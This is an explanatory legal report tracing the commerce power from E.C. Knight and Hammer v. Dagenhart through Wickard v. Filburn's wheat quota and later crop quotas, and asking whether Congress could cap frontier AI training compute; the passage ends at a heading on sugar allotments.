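# Can Congress Cap Production? The Commerce Power from Wickard v. Filburn to Frontier AI Training

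## The commerce power before 1942

The commerce clause of the United States Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce with foreign nations, among the states and with Indian tribes. In 1942 the Supreme Court held that it also lets Congress limit how much wheat a farmer grows, even if the wheat never leaves his farm. The question is whether Congress may limit how much private parties produce, including for their own use, and whether that power would extend to training advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. In this report, a production cap means any legal limit on how much of a thing people may make, whether it applies to each producer or to the nation as a whole.

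A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. A program works through the data and repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical settings so that its outputs fit better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations the run uses. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Since nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, bills usually identify frontier models by a threshold of training compute, such as 10^26 operations. The dispute over home-grown wheat in Wickard is relevant because a developer can train a model in its own data centre and keep it there, selling access to it or, for a while, selling nothing.

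### The constitutional texts

Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, so every federal law must rest on one of them. State legislatures can legislate on health, safety, morals and local business without such a grant, an authority that lawyers call the police power. To cap production, Congress would therefore have to identify a listed power, while a state acting within its own borders would not.

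The commerce clause, in Article I, section 8, gives Congress power to regulate commerce "among the several States", as well as commerce with other countries and with Indian tribes. It does not mention farming or manufacture. The same section ends with the necessary and proper clause, which lets Congress "make all Laws which shall be necessary and proper for carrying into Execution" its other powers. Courts have read that clause broadly since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), which held that Congress may pursue an end within its powers by any appropriate means that are plainly adapted to that end and that the Constitution does not prohibit.

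The Tenth Amendment, by contrast, reserves "to the States respectively, or to the people" the powers "not delegated to the United States by the Constitution" and not denied to the states. Whether this adds anything has long been disputed. In *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), a U.S. Supreme Court case about child labour, the federal government's lawyers argued that the reserved powers begin only where the power of Congress ends, so the amendment cannot help determine where it ends. Their opponents thought that the amendment protected whole subjects, including manufacture, from federal control. The opponents' view prevailed for most of the period before 1937.

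A litigant can also choose how much of a statute to challenge. In a facial challenge, the litigant argues that Congress had no power to pass the law and that no court should enforce it against anyone. In an as-applied challenge, the litigant accepts that the law may be valid in general and argues only that it cannot apply to them on the facts of their case. The child-labour case was a facial challenge. The dairy in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Wrightwood Dairy Co* (1942) instead argued that a federal milk-price law could not constitutionally apply to its business, which it ran entirely inside Illinois. People who produce for their own use tend to bring as-applied challenges, because they can accept that Congress may regulate the market and still argue that they are not part of it.

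### Production as a local matter

The classic statement that production lies outside commerce comes from an antitrust case. The American Sugar Refining Company acquired nearly complete control of the manufacture of refined sugar in the United States by buying the stock of four Philadelphia refineries, according to Open Casebook's *United States v. E.C. Knight*. The government sued under the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890. In January 1895, the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. E. C. Knight Company* limited the act to monopolies in interstate and international trade, excluding monopolies in manufacture.

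Chief Justice Melville Fuller wrote that "Commerce succeeds to manufacture, and is not a part of it" (Supreme Court Historical Society, *United States v. E.C. Knight Company (1895)*). He did not deny that whoever controls the making of a thing has some control over its sale, but he held that this control affected commerce "only incidentally and indirectly" (Georgia State University, *United States v. E. C. Knight Co (1895)*). Manufacture therefore belonged to the police power of the states. Even sugar that a refiner meant to sell in another state was not an article of interstate commerce while he was refining it. Eight justices took this view, and only John Marshall Harlan dissented. By Fuller's reasoning, a training run would count as manufacture, like sugar refining, because the developer makes the model before any commerce in it begins. Justice Clarence Thomas has urged the modern Court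 to return to something close to Fuller's view.

Congress responded to the distinction between making goods and trading them by regulating the trade. The child-labour act of 1916 barred a factory's goods from interstate and foreign commerce if, in the thirty days before the goods left, children under fourteen had worked there, or children of fourteen and fifteen had worked there more than eight hours a day, more than six days a week or at night. The act did not forbid employing children, and the government's lawyers stressed that a manufacturer could employ them as he pleased and that the law applied only when he shipped his goods to another state. A father whose two young sons worked in a cotton mill in Charlotte, North Carolina, sued to stop the act's enforcement.

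Dagenhart won by five votes to four. Justice William Day, writing for the majority in *Hammer*, had to explain why the Court had already upheld federal bans on moving lottery tickets, impure food and liquor across state lines, and on transporting women for prostitution. He answered that in each of those cases the harm depended on the interstate journey. Cotton cloth, by contrast, was harmless in his view, and any harm to the children was over before the shipment began. The government also had a good economic argument. A state that restricted child labour lost business to neighbours that did not, so the states could not solve the problem separately. Day replied that the commerce clause gave Congress no general authority to even out economic conditions among the states. He thought that if Congress could use a shipping ban to govern factory work, it could govern anything local the same way.

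Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the four dissenters. He argued that to regulate is to prohibit something, that this statute on its face prohibited only carriage across a state line, and that courts should not consider its purpose or side effects. His dissent later became the law, but his opening concession is more revealing for a production cap. He agreed that Congress could not meddle *directly* with a state's control over methods of production, and supposed that no one denied it. So in 1918 no justice defended direct federal regulation of production.

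The first large federal programme to cut output came fifteen years later, and the Supreme Court struck it down in *United States v. Butler* (1936). Under the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, the Secretary of Agriculture contracted to pay farmers to reduce their acreage. The aim was to raise crop prices until farmers had the same purchasing power as in a base period, which for most crops ran from 1909 to 1914. The money came from a tax on the first processor of the crop, at a rate equal to the gap between the current farm price and the target price. The receivers of Hoosac Mills, a cotton-milling company, refused to pay the tax.

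The Court sided with the mill, by a vote of 6–3 according to the encyclopedia entry *Butler, United States v. 297 U.S. 1 (1936)*. Justice Owen Roberts called agricultural production "a purely local activity". He reasoned that the Constitution gave Congress no power to regulate it, and that Congress could not use tax money to buy compliance it had no right to command. He did not accept that the contracts were voluntary, since a farmer who refused would have to compete with neighbours who took the payments and could undersell him. Roberts also argued that, by the same principle, if factories were making too many shoes, Congress could pay each manufacturer to cut output and tax shoe shops to fund the payments, a result he presented as unacceptable.

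*Butler* is weaker authority against production caps than it seems. The government defended the act under the power to tax and spend, not the commerce clause, which the Court put aside as irrelevant. Nobody argued that surplus crops in one state depress prices in all the others, so the Court never had to address the point. In 1938 Congress passed a farm act that rested on the commerce power, and the Court upheld its tobacco quotas in *Mulford v. Smith* (1939).

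When the government did argue from effects on interstate commerce, the Court let Congress regulate only activities whose effects were direct. *Schechter Poultry* (1935) concerned slaughterhouse operators in New York City who had broken a federal code on wages, hours and selling practices. Although most of their birds came from other states, the Court found that their conduct affected interstate commerce only indirectly, like that of any local business that handles goods from elsewhere.

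A year later, *Carter Coal* applied the distinction even more strictly. The Bituminous Coal Conservation Act of 1935 regulated coal prices, minimum wages and maximum hours, and gave tax refunds to companies that complied, according to Georgia State University's *Carter v. Carter Coal Company (1936)*. James W. Carter, a shareholder, sued his own company to defeat the Act. Open Casebook's *Carter v. Carter Coal Co* records that the Court struck it down five to four, in an opinion by Justice George Sutherland. As in *Hammer*, the Court treated production, here mining, as separate from commerce. Sutherland reasoned that whether an effect is direct depends on how the cause produces it, not on how large it is. If one man's mining of a single ton for interstate sale affects commerce indirectly, mining more tons cannot make the effect direct, so no volume of production could bring a producer within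 federal reach. The aggregation principle that courts now use is the reverse, because it measures the effect over everyone who does the same thing.

### How the barrier gave way

The Court had taken a different approach in the *Shreveport* rate case of 1914. Railroads charged more to carry goods from Shreveport, Louisiana, into eastern Texas than to carry them comparable distances within Texas, where a state commission controlled the rates. This favored merchants in Dallas and Houston over those in Shreveport. The federal Interstate Commerce Commission ordered the railroads to end the discrimination. The Court upheld the order, even though it governed rates for journeys wholly inside Texas, because Congress could protect interstate traffic from injury whatever the source. Since the case involved a railroad that carried interstate and local traffic on the same track, the decision could coexist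 with *Hammer* and *Carter Coal* for two decades as a rule about transport.

*National Labor Relations Board v. Jones & Laughlin Steel Corp.* (1937) extended the reasoning to manufacturing. The New Georgia Encyclopedia's *United States v. Darby* dates the Court's change of direction to the months after President Franklin Roosevelt's landslide re-election in 1936. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protected workers' right to organise, and the board that enforced it had ordered a steelmaker to reinstate men dismissed for union activity at its works in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The company argued, following *Carter Coal*, that these men worked in manufacturing rather than commerce. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes looked instead at the whole enterprise, which brought in ore from other states and sent steel to the national market, and reasoned that a strike at Aliquippa would immediately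 stop that flow. Writing for a majority of five, he held that Congress may regulate local activity when its relation to interstate commerce is so close and substantial that Congress must control it to protect that commerce. This holding grew into the modern substantial effects test, under which Congress may regulate local activity that substantially affects interstate commerce.

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 brought the child-labour question back to the Court, this time over wages and hours. The act barred goods from interstate commerce if the workers who made them were paid less than the minimum wage or worked more than the maximum hours, and it required employers to meet those standards when producing goods for interstate commerce. The government prosecuted a lumber manufacturer in Statesboro, Georgia, and in *United States v. Darby* (1941) a unanimous Court upheld both parts of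 the act. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone, who had dissented in *Butler*, wrote the opinion. The encyclopedia entry *Darby Lumber Company, United States v. 312 U.S. 100 (1941)* credits him with dropping the language of direct and indirect effects and returning to basic principles about the scope of Congress's power.

Stone adopted Holmes's dissent on the shipping ban and overruled *Hammer*. He held that Congress may exclude goods from interstate commerce and that judges may not review its motive, even if its real target is conditions in the factory. The wage and hour rules went further than Holmes had been willing to go, because they regulated production directly. Stone upheld them as a reasonable means of keeping the forbidden goods out of interstate commerce, and observed that many small producers together may have a large effect on competition. He treated the Tenth Amendment as a truism that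 the states keep whatever they have not surrendered.

A ban on interstate sales of AI models trained above some ceiling would look much like the shipping ban in *Darby*, and an objection that Congress's real aim was to stop the training would fail under the commerce clause. But a developer that trains a model and keeps it has shipped nothing. To regulate that developer, Congress would need the other power upheld in *Darby*, the power over production itself, but the production in that case was for interstate sale.

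In *Wrightwood Dairy*, decided on 2 February 1942, the Court rejected another defence. A 1939 federal order set minimum prices that milk handlers in the Chicago area had to pay farmers. About 40 per cent of the area's milk came from other states, but Wrightwood bought and sold all its milk in Illinois and never mixed it with milk from elsewhere. Its only connection with the out-of-state milk was competition. The court of appeals thought that was not enough, although it conceded that the whole price scheme might collapse if businesses like Wrightwood stayed outside it. The court of appeals saw a gap between state and federal power that Congress could not fill.

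Stone, writing again, denied that there was a gap. His reasoning depended on the order's pricing system, which set a higher price for some uses of milk than for others and then pooled the proceeds so that every farmer received one average, "uniform" price. If the price were $3 for drinking milk and $1 for milk made into cheese, and equal amounts of each were sold, the uniform price would be $2. A regulated handler who sold only drinking milk would pay his farmers $2 and put $1 into the pool. A handler outside the order could pay farmers $2.20, more than the uniform price, and still buy milk for 80 cents less than his regulated rivals. Those rivals would then have to lose the market or force their own prices down, and federal control of the interstate milk would fail.

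So the power to fix the price of interstate milk included whatever control of local milk was needed to maintain that price. The test was the effect on interstate commerce "or its regulation", which let Congress reach local conduct that undermined a federal scheme as well as conduct that harmed trade itself. Stone also rejected the suggestion that Congress could regulate local dealings only by people who also did some interstate business. Whether a particular person traded across state lines was "fortuitous", and the injury was the same either way. That leaves very little of the as-applied defence for a business whose only argument is that it operates within one state.

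The dairy also argued that the wording of the statute excluded it. The act covered milk handling that "directly" burdens or affects interstate commerce, and Congress had dropped an earlier reference to products "in competition with" interstate goods. The dairy read both choices as narrowing the act. Stone concluded from the committee reports that Congress had instead meant to claim the full extent of the commerce power. It had taken the word "directly" from *Schechter*, the 1935 case in which the Court relied on that word to keep New York's slaughterhouses outside federal control. The act therefore reached the Illinois dairy.

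Wrightwood, however, sold its milk. The order fixed a price but did not limit how much each farmer could produce, and Stone's opinion did not address a producer who kept his output for himself.

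## The wheat quota and the Wickard decision

Nine months after *Wrightwood Dairy*, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) addressed a producer Stone had left out, one who kept his output for himself. Roscoe Filburn kept dairy cattle and poultry on his farm in Montgomery County, Ohio, and sowed a small field of winter wheat each autumn. He usually sold some of the wheat, fed some to his animals, ground some into flour for the household and saved the rest for seed. In 1941 he grew about twice as much as federal rules allowed, and county officials charged him a $117.11 penalty. He sued to stop them from collecting it.

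### How the quota worked

Congress passed the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1938 two years after *Butler*, this time relying on the commerce power. The country had a glut of wheat. Exports had fallen from more than 25 per cent of the American crop in the 1920s to less than 10 per cent in the ten years to 1940, largely because foreign farmers were growing more and foreign governments were restricting imports. Some grain elevators turned wheat away, and railroads refused shipments to prevent further congestion.

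The government supported the price of wheat with nonrecourse loans against the crop. A farmer who could not sell his wheat for more than he had borrowed could hand over the wheat and keep the money. The loan rate therefore worked as a minimum price, and a high minimum price encourages farmers to plant more. For this reason, as the legal scholar Jim Chen (2008) points out in *The Story of Wickard v. Filburn*, virtually every price support comes with some control on supply. In 1941 farmers who cooperated with the wheat programme received about $1.16 a bushel on average, while the world price was 40 cents.

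As the first step in controlling supply, the Secretary of Agriculture set a national acreage allotment each year for the next wheat crop and divided it among the states, then their counties, and finally individual farms. A farmer who planted within his allotment qualified for loans at the full rate.

Congress added a marketing quota for surplus years. It fixed the number of bushels a farm could market without penalty. The Secretary had to proclaim a quota by 15 May if the total supply of wheat on 1 July, the start of the marketing year, would exceed a normal year's domestic consumption and exports by more than 35 per cent. He then had to hold a referendum before 10 June of the farmers the quota would bind, and suspend it if more than one-third of those voting opposed it.

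A quota therefore required a surplus and the consent of two-thirds of the voting growers. Secretary Claude Wickard had both in 1941. The growers voted on 31 May, and 81 per cent favoured the quota. Ohio's farmers voted against it, according to Chen, but the count was national, so it still bound them.

An amendment to the act on 26 May, five days before the vote, changed what the quota limited. Until then, a farmer owed 15 cents a bushel on any wheat he marketed above his quota. Congress had defined marketing to include feeding wheat to poultry or livestock if the farmer sold the animals or their products, so a dairy farmer owed the penalty even if he used his surplus as feed. A farmer who ate his surplus, or sowed it, owed nothing. The amendment treated all wheat from acreage above the allotment as available for marketing, whatever the farmer meant to do with it. It raised the penalty to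 half the loan rate, which came to 49 cents a bushel. It also gave the government a lien, or legal claim, on the farmer's entire wheat crop until he paid.

After this change the quota was close to a production cap, although a farmer still had ways to grow extra wheat without paying:

- He could store the excess under the Secretary's regulations and sell it in a later year, either to fill out that year's quota or once quotas had ended. In the meantime he could borrow about 59 cents a bushel against it.
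- He could surrender it to the Secretary, who paid nothing for it.
- He could cut it and feed it to his animals as hay, because the penalty fell due only when he threshed the wheat and so separated the grain from the straw.

Congress also exempted every farm with no more than fifteen acres of wheat.

### Mulford v. Smith and the limit on marketing

The Supreme Court had already upheld quotas under the same act in *Mulford v. Smith* (1939), in which farmers in southern Georgia and northern Florida challenged the quotas on their 1938 crop of flue-cured tobacco. The tobacco scheme resembled the one for wheat. A surplus triggered it, more than one-third of the voting growers could block it, and officials divided the national quota among states and then farms. The auction warehouse paid a penalty of half the market price of the excess and deducted it from the farmer's proceeds, so the growers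 sued their warehousemen to stop the deductions, which came to about $374,000.

Justice Roberts, who had called farm production purely local in *Butler*, wrote the opinion upholding the tobacco quotas. He avoided contradicting himself by denying that Congress was regulating production. The act set no limit on planting and imposed no penalty for growing too much. It applied at the auction warehouse, "the throat where tobacco enters the stream of commerce". At least two-thirds of the flue-cured tobacco sold at auction went straight to another state or abroad, and in Georgia out-of-state buyers took almost all of it. When a farmer brought his tobacco to auction, nobody knew which buyer would take it, so a rule for interstate sales had to cover every sale. Roberts added that Congress could ban a commodity from interstate commerce altogether and could therefore take the smaller step of limiting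 the amount. The reference publisher EBSCO observes that he left out the Tenth Amendment and so upheld the second farm act without directly reversing *Butler*.

Justice Pierce Butler dissented, joined by Justice James McReynolds. He argued that a farmer raises tobacco only to sell it, so punishing him for selling is the same as punishing him for growing. This is hard to dispute as a description of how the quota affected a farmer. The majority replied that a grower could keep his surplus and sell it another year. These growers had no facilities to store it, but Roberts thought this made no legal difference.

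The growers also argued that Congress had unconstitutionally delegated its lawmaking power to the Secretary, because the standard for calculating farm quotas was too vague. Roberts answered that Congress had given the Secretary definite instructions. The national quota had to bring the supply to a "reserve supply level" defined in the act. Each state's share depended on its production over the previous five years, with adjustments for listed causes such as plant disease. Each farm's share depended mainly on its past marketing, with allowances for factors such as drought, flood, and available land and equipment. A farmer could dispute his quota before a local review committee and then in court. A statute that let an official set a ceiling on training compute would raise the same objection, and *Mulford* gives an idea of how much detail satisfied the Court in 1939.

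Roberts's approach suited tobacco because growers have no use for the raw leaf and must bring it to market. Wheat was harder to control at the point of sale. The government's brief in Filburn's case described over a million farmers selling wheat through almost innumerable outlets and using a substantial quantity at home, mostly as feed and seed. If the quota had covered only sales, Chen explains, a farmer with livestock could have evaded it by feeding them his wheat. To control the wheat supply, Congress had to regulate grain that never left the farm, which *Mulford* did not cover.

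### Filburn's crop in numbers

Filburn learned his allotment in July 1940, before he sowed. It was 11.1 acres, with a normal yield of 20.1 bushels an acre. He sowed 23 acres and, according to a Dayton newspaper that Chen cites, harvested 462 bushels, almost exactly the normal yield for that area. The penalty followed from simple arithmetic:

- Excess acreage: 23 − 11.1 = 11.9 acres
- Excess wheat: 11.9 × 20.1 = 239 bushels
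- Penalty: 239 × $0.49 = $117.11

At the old rate of 15 cents, Filburn would have owed at most $35.85. He did not pay the penalty, store the excess, or surrender it. The county committee therefore refused him a marketing card, which protected buyers from liability for the penalty. Without the card, he could not readily sell even the 223 bushels within his quota.

The fifteen-acre exemption makes it unlikely that the quota stopped a family from growing its own bread, though people often tell the story that way. At Filburn's yield, fifteen acres would produce about 300 bushels a year. At 60 pounds a bushel, that is some 18,000 pounds, or nearly 50 pounds a day. When he planted, the exemption was smaller and covered only farms whose normal production was under 200 bushels, the yield of about ten acres of his land, but even that is far more than a household eats.

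A three-judge federal court ruled for Filburn by two votes to one. The majority objected to a radio speech on 19 May 1941 in which Wickard had urged farmers to approve the quota, saying that they should not be "penalized" for having provided insurance against food shortages. He told them about the higher loans in the pending amendment but not the higher penalty. The majority thought that the speech had misled the voters, and that Congress could not fairly raise the penalty on a crop already in the ground. Only Judge Florence Allen, who dissented, considered the commerce power, and she would have upheld the act.

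The government appealed, and the U.S. Supreme Court called the complaint about the speech frivolous. Nothing in the record suggested that the speech had misled anyone or showed how many farmers had listened to it at 11:30 on a May morning. The justices found the commerce question harder. They heard argument in May 1942 and then ordered a second argument, limited to whether Congress could regulate wheat that a farmer consumed on his own farm.

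In the second round of argument, the government restated the question. It argued that Congress wanted to control the amount of wheat on the market and its price, not consumption for its own sake, and that this required controlling the whole supply, including the wheat farmers used themselves. Filburn's lawyers replied that treating a farmer's own feed, seed and food as competition with commercial wheat reduced the idea of competition to absurdity. They warned that the government's theory could lead, step by step, to absolutism.

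### Jackson's reasoning

Justice Robert Jackson, who had represented the government in *Mulford* as Solicitor General, wrote the unanimous opinion. Ballotpedia's *Wickard v. Filburn* lists the vote as 8–0. Jackson began by admitting that the case went further than earlier ones. *Darby* had settled that Congress may regulate the production of goods for commerce, but no decision had yet allowed it to regulate production when none of the product was intended for interstate commerce or mixed with goods that were.

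The government had tried to avoid the problem by arguing, as in *Mulford*, that the act regulated only marketing. Jackson instead accepted that the quota covered everything a farmer might harvest for sale or for his own needs, and he denied that it mattered whether one called this regulating production, consumption or marketing. He based this view on the history of the Court's commerce cases. For nearly a century, he wrote, they had mostly concerned whether a state had interfered with trade, and judges deciding them had sometimes described production as a matter for the states. Congress made little use of its commerce power until the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 and the Sherman Act of 1890. In *Knight*, the Court applied the old descriptions to the new federal laws. It then measured federal power by economic effects in *Shreveport*, and Jackson thought that after this a court could no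 longer decide a case by labeling the activity.

Jackson dealt with the terms "direct" and "indirect" in the same way. In some older opinions, he observed, judges had used "direct" to state a result they had reached on other grounds, and in others they had used it to mean "substantial". That left a question of fact and degree. Even if an activity is local and is not commerce, Congress may reach it if it has a substantial economic effect on interstate commerce. For Jackson, an activity's local character could still help a court decide whether Congress had meant to cover it, and whether a state could regulate it when Congress had not acted.

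He then had to show that wheat grown for home use had such an effect, and he relied on facts about the industry that both sides had agreed on. Sixteen states grew more wheat than they used, and the other thirty-two bought from them. Farmers in Washington state sold 90 per cent of their 1940 crop, by value, while those in Wisconsin sold only 29 per cent. Consumption on the farm was the most variable part of demand. It appeared to vary by more than 20 per cent of average production, while the amounts that people ate and farmers sowed changed little from year to year. A government trying to hold the price steady by matching supply to demand had to account for a swing of that size.

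Home-grown wheat could affect the market in two ways. First, if the price rises, a farmer may sell threshed wheat he had stored for his own use, which holds the price down. Jackson described such wheat as overhanging the market. Second, even if he never sells it, a farmer who feeds his own wheat to his cows does not buy wheat for them, so market demand falls by the amount he would have bought. In this sense, Jackson wrote, home-grown wheat "competes with wheat in commerce".

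Congress wanted to raise the price of wheat, and earlier cases had established that it could regulate prices in interstate trade. It could do so by increasing demand as well as by limiting supply, and a rule that led farmers to buy feed on the market increased demand. Jackson accepted that Filburn's own effect might be trivial, but held that this did not exempt him because his contribution, "taken together with that of many others similarly situated, is far from trivial". On whether home use would undermine the price programme, Jackson deferred to Congress, which "may properly have considered" that it would if home-grown wheat were entirely outside the scheme. Courts later developed this kind of deference into the rational basis standard, under which they ask only whether Congress could reasonably have believed that the effect exists.

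### The aggregation principle as a sum

The principle can be written as a sum. Let C be the class of people who do the same thing, and let eᵢ be the effect that one member, i, has on interstate commerce. The total effect of the class is

E(C) = Σ eᵢ, added up over every i in C.

Under *Wickard*, Congress may regulate any activity in a class, however small that activity's own effect on interstate commerce, if Congress could reasonably regard the combined effect of the whole class as substantial. *Carter Coal* had ruled out adding effects together in this way.

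Filburn's excess of 239 bushels was less than one part in two million of a crop of 500 million bushels, a low figure for the time. If each of the million growers in the government's brief had exceeded his allotment by the same amount, the total excess would have been 239 million bushels, nearly half of that crop. That assumption is far too strong, but if only one grower in ten had done so, the excess would still have been about 24 million bushels, nearly 5 per cent of the crop. The 20 per cent variation that Jackson cited would come to 100 million bushels, more than 400,000 times Filburn's excess.

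These figures overstate the effect because they count every bushel grown at home as a bushel not bought. A farmer who could not grow his own feed wheat might buy corn instead, or keep fewer cows. A more careful estimate is eᵢ = sᵢhᵢ, where hᵢ is the amount farmer i grows for his own use and sᵢ is the share of it he would otherwise have bought as wheat. If that share were a quarter, Filburn's excess would have displaced about 60 bushels of purchases. Jackson did not estimate the share. He did not need to if the total would be substantial even with a small share, and the deferential standard left the estimate to Congress.

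The choice of class matters more than the discount. The effects in *Wickard* all ran in the same direction, so widening the class could only increase the total, and narrowing it enough could always make the total trivial. Suppose a farmer grew wheat above his allotment and baked all of it into bread for his family. He belongs to the class of farmers who use their own wheat, whose consumption varied by more than 20 per cent of average production. He also belongs to the smaller class of farmers who grow wheat to eat at home, and Jackson had said that the amount of wheat eaten as food hardly varied. A court could therefore find a substantial effect or a slight one, depending on which class it chose.

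Jackson gave no method for deciding who is "similarly situated". He used the class that Congress had drawn, which was every farm with more than fifteen acres of wheat that exceeded its allotment. The Court later treated this as a rule. Chen quotes *Maryland v. Wirtz* (1968), where the Court said that courts may not "excise, as trivial, individual instances" from a class of activities that Congress has rationally defined. Two years earlier, the justices had summarily reversed an appeals court that exempted wheat grown at state mental and penal institutions from the federal acreage limits. Congress could therefore strongly influence the outcome of a case by how it defined the class. But in a class with only a few members, such as the developers of frontier models, the total effect can be large only if some of the individual effects are large.

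### Due process

Filburn also relied on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to take a person's property without due process of law. He claimed a right to plant wheat and use it as he saw fit without a penalty, and did not complain that his share of the national quota was unfairly small. The Supreme Court rejected this claim partly because nobody can control a total supply without controlling the individual supplies that make it up. Jackson also stressed that farmers who kept to their allotments had what amounted to a guaranteed minimum return, far above the world price, and that even farmers who exceeded them could store the surplus and borrow against it. He doubted that the programme burdened Filburn more than it benefited him, and he saw no denial of due process when the government regulates something it subsidises.

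The retroactivity claim was stronger. When Filburn sowed his wheat, the penalty was 15 cents a bushel and applied only to wheat he marketed. Before the harvest, Congress more than tripled the rate and extended it to all his excess wheat. Jackson answered that threshing triggered the penalty, and Filburn threshed after the amendment became law. Before threshing, he could have cut the extra wheat for hay and owed nothing, and he had not tried to show that this would have cost him money. Congress had also raised the loan available on his stored surplus from about 34 cents a bushel to about 59. The Court had used similar reasoning in *Mulford*, treating the law as aimed at the later sale, which the farmer had not yet made.

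Much of this depends on the subsidy. If Congress capped the output of an industry that received no price support, the government's lawyers could still argue that limiting total output requires limiting each producer's output, but they could not argue that producers gained more from the programme than they lost.

### Criticisms of the decision

Chen thinks Filburn ran a small business. Many people instead assume he was a subsistence farmer, as *Dean Jim Chen's Work Cited in NYT* (2012) notes in relaying a *New York Times* account of the case. About 75 customers a day came to the farm for milk and eggs, according to a letter from Filburn's daughter that Chen uses. The wheat Filburn fed to his animals reached the market as milk, eggs and poultry. On this reading, the feed wheat was a raw material for his business, and regulating it went only a little beyond *Darby*.

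Jackson, however, did not decide the case on that ground. He noted that the record did not expressly state what Filburn intended to do with the crop, and that the penalty applied whether or not a farmer meant to sell any. He upheld the act as a regulation of production "wholly for consumption on the farm". So the holding is broader than Chen's facts would have required. Those facts still matter to anyone who wants to confine *Wickard* to businesses, and later courts have used the commercial character of Filburn's farm. Chen finds this ironic, because Jackson had refused to let such classifications decide a case.

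Critics and defenders also disagree about how new the decision was. In *Wickard v. Filburn (1942)*, the Institute for Justice, a libertarian public-interest law firm, accuses the Court of inventing the aggregation principle because there was no interstate commerce to regulate. Chen shows that the principle was older. *Darby* had relied on the combined effect of many small producers a year earlier, and in *Fainblatt*, a 1939 labour case, the Court had said that the commerce power does not depend on the volume of trade in a particular case. Chen also quotes Robert Stern, who wrote in 1946 that *Wickard* added little to *Darby*. Stern had worked on the government's briefs in both *Mulford* and *Wickard*, so he was hardly neutral. The critics are right that the Court broke new ground by covering goods that the producer never meant to sell, which by Jackson's account no earlier case had done.

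A more serious objection is that almost anything people do for themselves replaces something they might have bought. A vegetable garden replaces groceries, and a parent who looks after a child at home replaces a paid carer. If enough people do the same thing, the effect on the national market is large. Early commentators saw the problem. A note in the *Columbia Law Review* in 1943 described the decision as resting on "a rather extended concept of competition", and another in the *Georgetown Law Journal* raised the question of what limits remained on Congress's power.

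A defender can reply that much more than substitution supported Jackson's ruling. Wheat was a uniform commodity with a national price. Congress was already regulating that price, and the agreed facts showed that home use was large and unstable enough to upset the programme. Very few household activities are like this. But Jackson did not make these features conditions of the rule. He wrote that Congress may reach a local activity "whatever its nature" if the economic effect is substantial, and a lawyer could accurately quote him to defend a federal rule on vegetable gardens. The narrower reading fits the facts of the case better than it fits his words, so later decisions limiting *Wickard* had to supply their own conditions.

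Jackson was sceptical that judges could supply limits on the commerce power. He cited Chief Justice John Marshall's warning, in *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824), that the effective restraints on the power are political, not judicial. When Filburn objected that the act forced him to buy wheat for the benefit of large specialised growers, Jackson replied that regulation commonly helps some people at the expense of others, that Congress should settle such conflicts, and that the Court should not judge the plan's wisdom or fairness. The labels he discarded had at least given judges a limit they could apply without weighing economic evidence. In *Formalism and Realism in Commerce Clause Jurisprudence* (2000), the legal historian Barry Cushman warns against treating the older case law as preposterous, since many intelligent people took it seriously.

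The 1941 referendum partly supports Jackson's confidence in politics, because four out of five voting growers accepted the limit on their own crops. It also shows that a political safeguard is weak protection for a minority. Farmers who grew wheat mainly to feed their own animals had different interests from those who grew it to sell, and Ohio's growers voted no but were bound by the national result.

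## Production caps Congress has imposed since 1942

Congress has continued to cap production since *Wickard*, and several of its caps are in force today. Some, like the 1941 wheat quota, are meant to raise the prices producers receive. Others are meant to prevent harm from addictive drugs, chemicals that damage the atmosphere, or material for nuclear weapons. Jackson's reasoning fits the price-raising caps almost exactly, because their whole purpose is to change an interstate price. Caps on harmful products need a somewhat different argument, and a limit on AI training would be more like these.

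### Crop quotas after Wickard

Secretary Wickard suspended the wheat quotas in 1943, when wartime demand was using up the surplus, and a later Secretary brought them back for the 1954 crop. Some farmers continued to resist, and a federal judge in Texas refused to enforce the penalty against one of them. The Supreme Court reversed in *United States v. Haley* (1959), relying on *Wickard* and issuing no full opinion.

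By then Congress had exempted much of the wheat that farmers grew for their own use. From the 1958 crop onwards, a farmer with no more than thirty acres of wheat could avoid the penalty if he used the entire crop on the farm. Filburn's 23 acres would have qualified, as long as he sold none of the wheat. Congress had evidently decided that the price programme could survive without controlling these farms. The exemption shows that a cap can be constitutional without being needed, which is consistent with Jackson's opinion because he asked only whether Congress could reasonably think the control necessary.

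Wheat growers ended the mandatory quotas in May 1963, when they voted down a programme for the next year's crop that offered about $2 a bushel on most of their wheat in return for binding limits. Five days before the vote, as a further inducement, Kennedy (1963) said in *Statement by the President on the Feed Grain Bill* that if growers approved the programme, they could plant wheat on feed grain acres and feed grains on wheat acres. Time's *The Administration Who's in the Stew* recounts that the administration also threatened not to back any substitute programme if growers refused, and that one Agriculture Department official said, "Let them stew in their own juice."

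Fewer than half of the farmers voted yes, and the programme needed two-thirds. *The Wheat Situation* (1963), by the Agriculture Department's Outlook and Situation Board, forecast that the support price would fall to about $1.25 a bushel. That was half of parity, the purchasing-power target that farm acts had used since 1933. Only farmers who kept within their acreage allotments qualified for even this lower price, but those who exceeded them no longer owed a penalty.

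Forecasters at the time estimated that growers could lose $600 million in a year, so many seem to have voted against their immediate financial interest. In *The 1963 Wheat Referendum*, Daft (1964) compared the results across 28 states and found that part-time farmers and members of the Farm Bureau, a farm lobby, tended to vote no, while small wheat producers, tobacco growers and Kennedy's supporters tended to vote yes. These findings are only rough indications because the data were for states, not individual voters. Congress passed a voluntary programme in 1964 despite the threats, and later farm acts have suspended the wheat quotas without repealing them.

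Peanut and tobacco quotas lasted longer. By the 1980s anyone could grow peanuts, but a farmer without a quota generally had to export them or sell them for crushing into oil. Congress ended the system in 2002 and paid quota holders 55 cents for each pound of quota. The tobacco programme, descended from the one in *Mulford*, based its quotas on the amount cigarette makers said they intended to buy plus average exports over three years, adjusted for stocks. When Congress abolished it in 2004, it provided $7 a pound for the owners of quotas and $3 a pound for the growers who used them, and charged the cost to tobacco manufacturers and importers.

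### The sugar allotments

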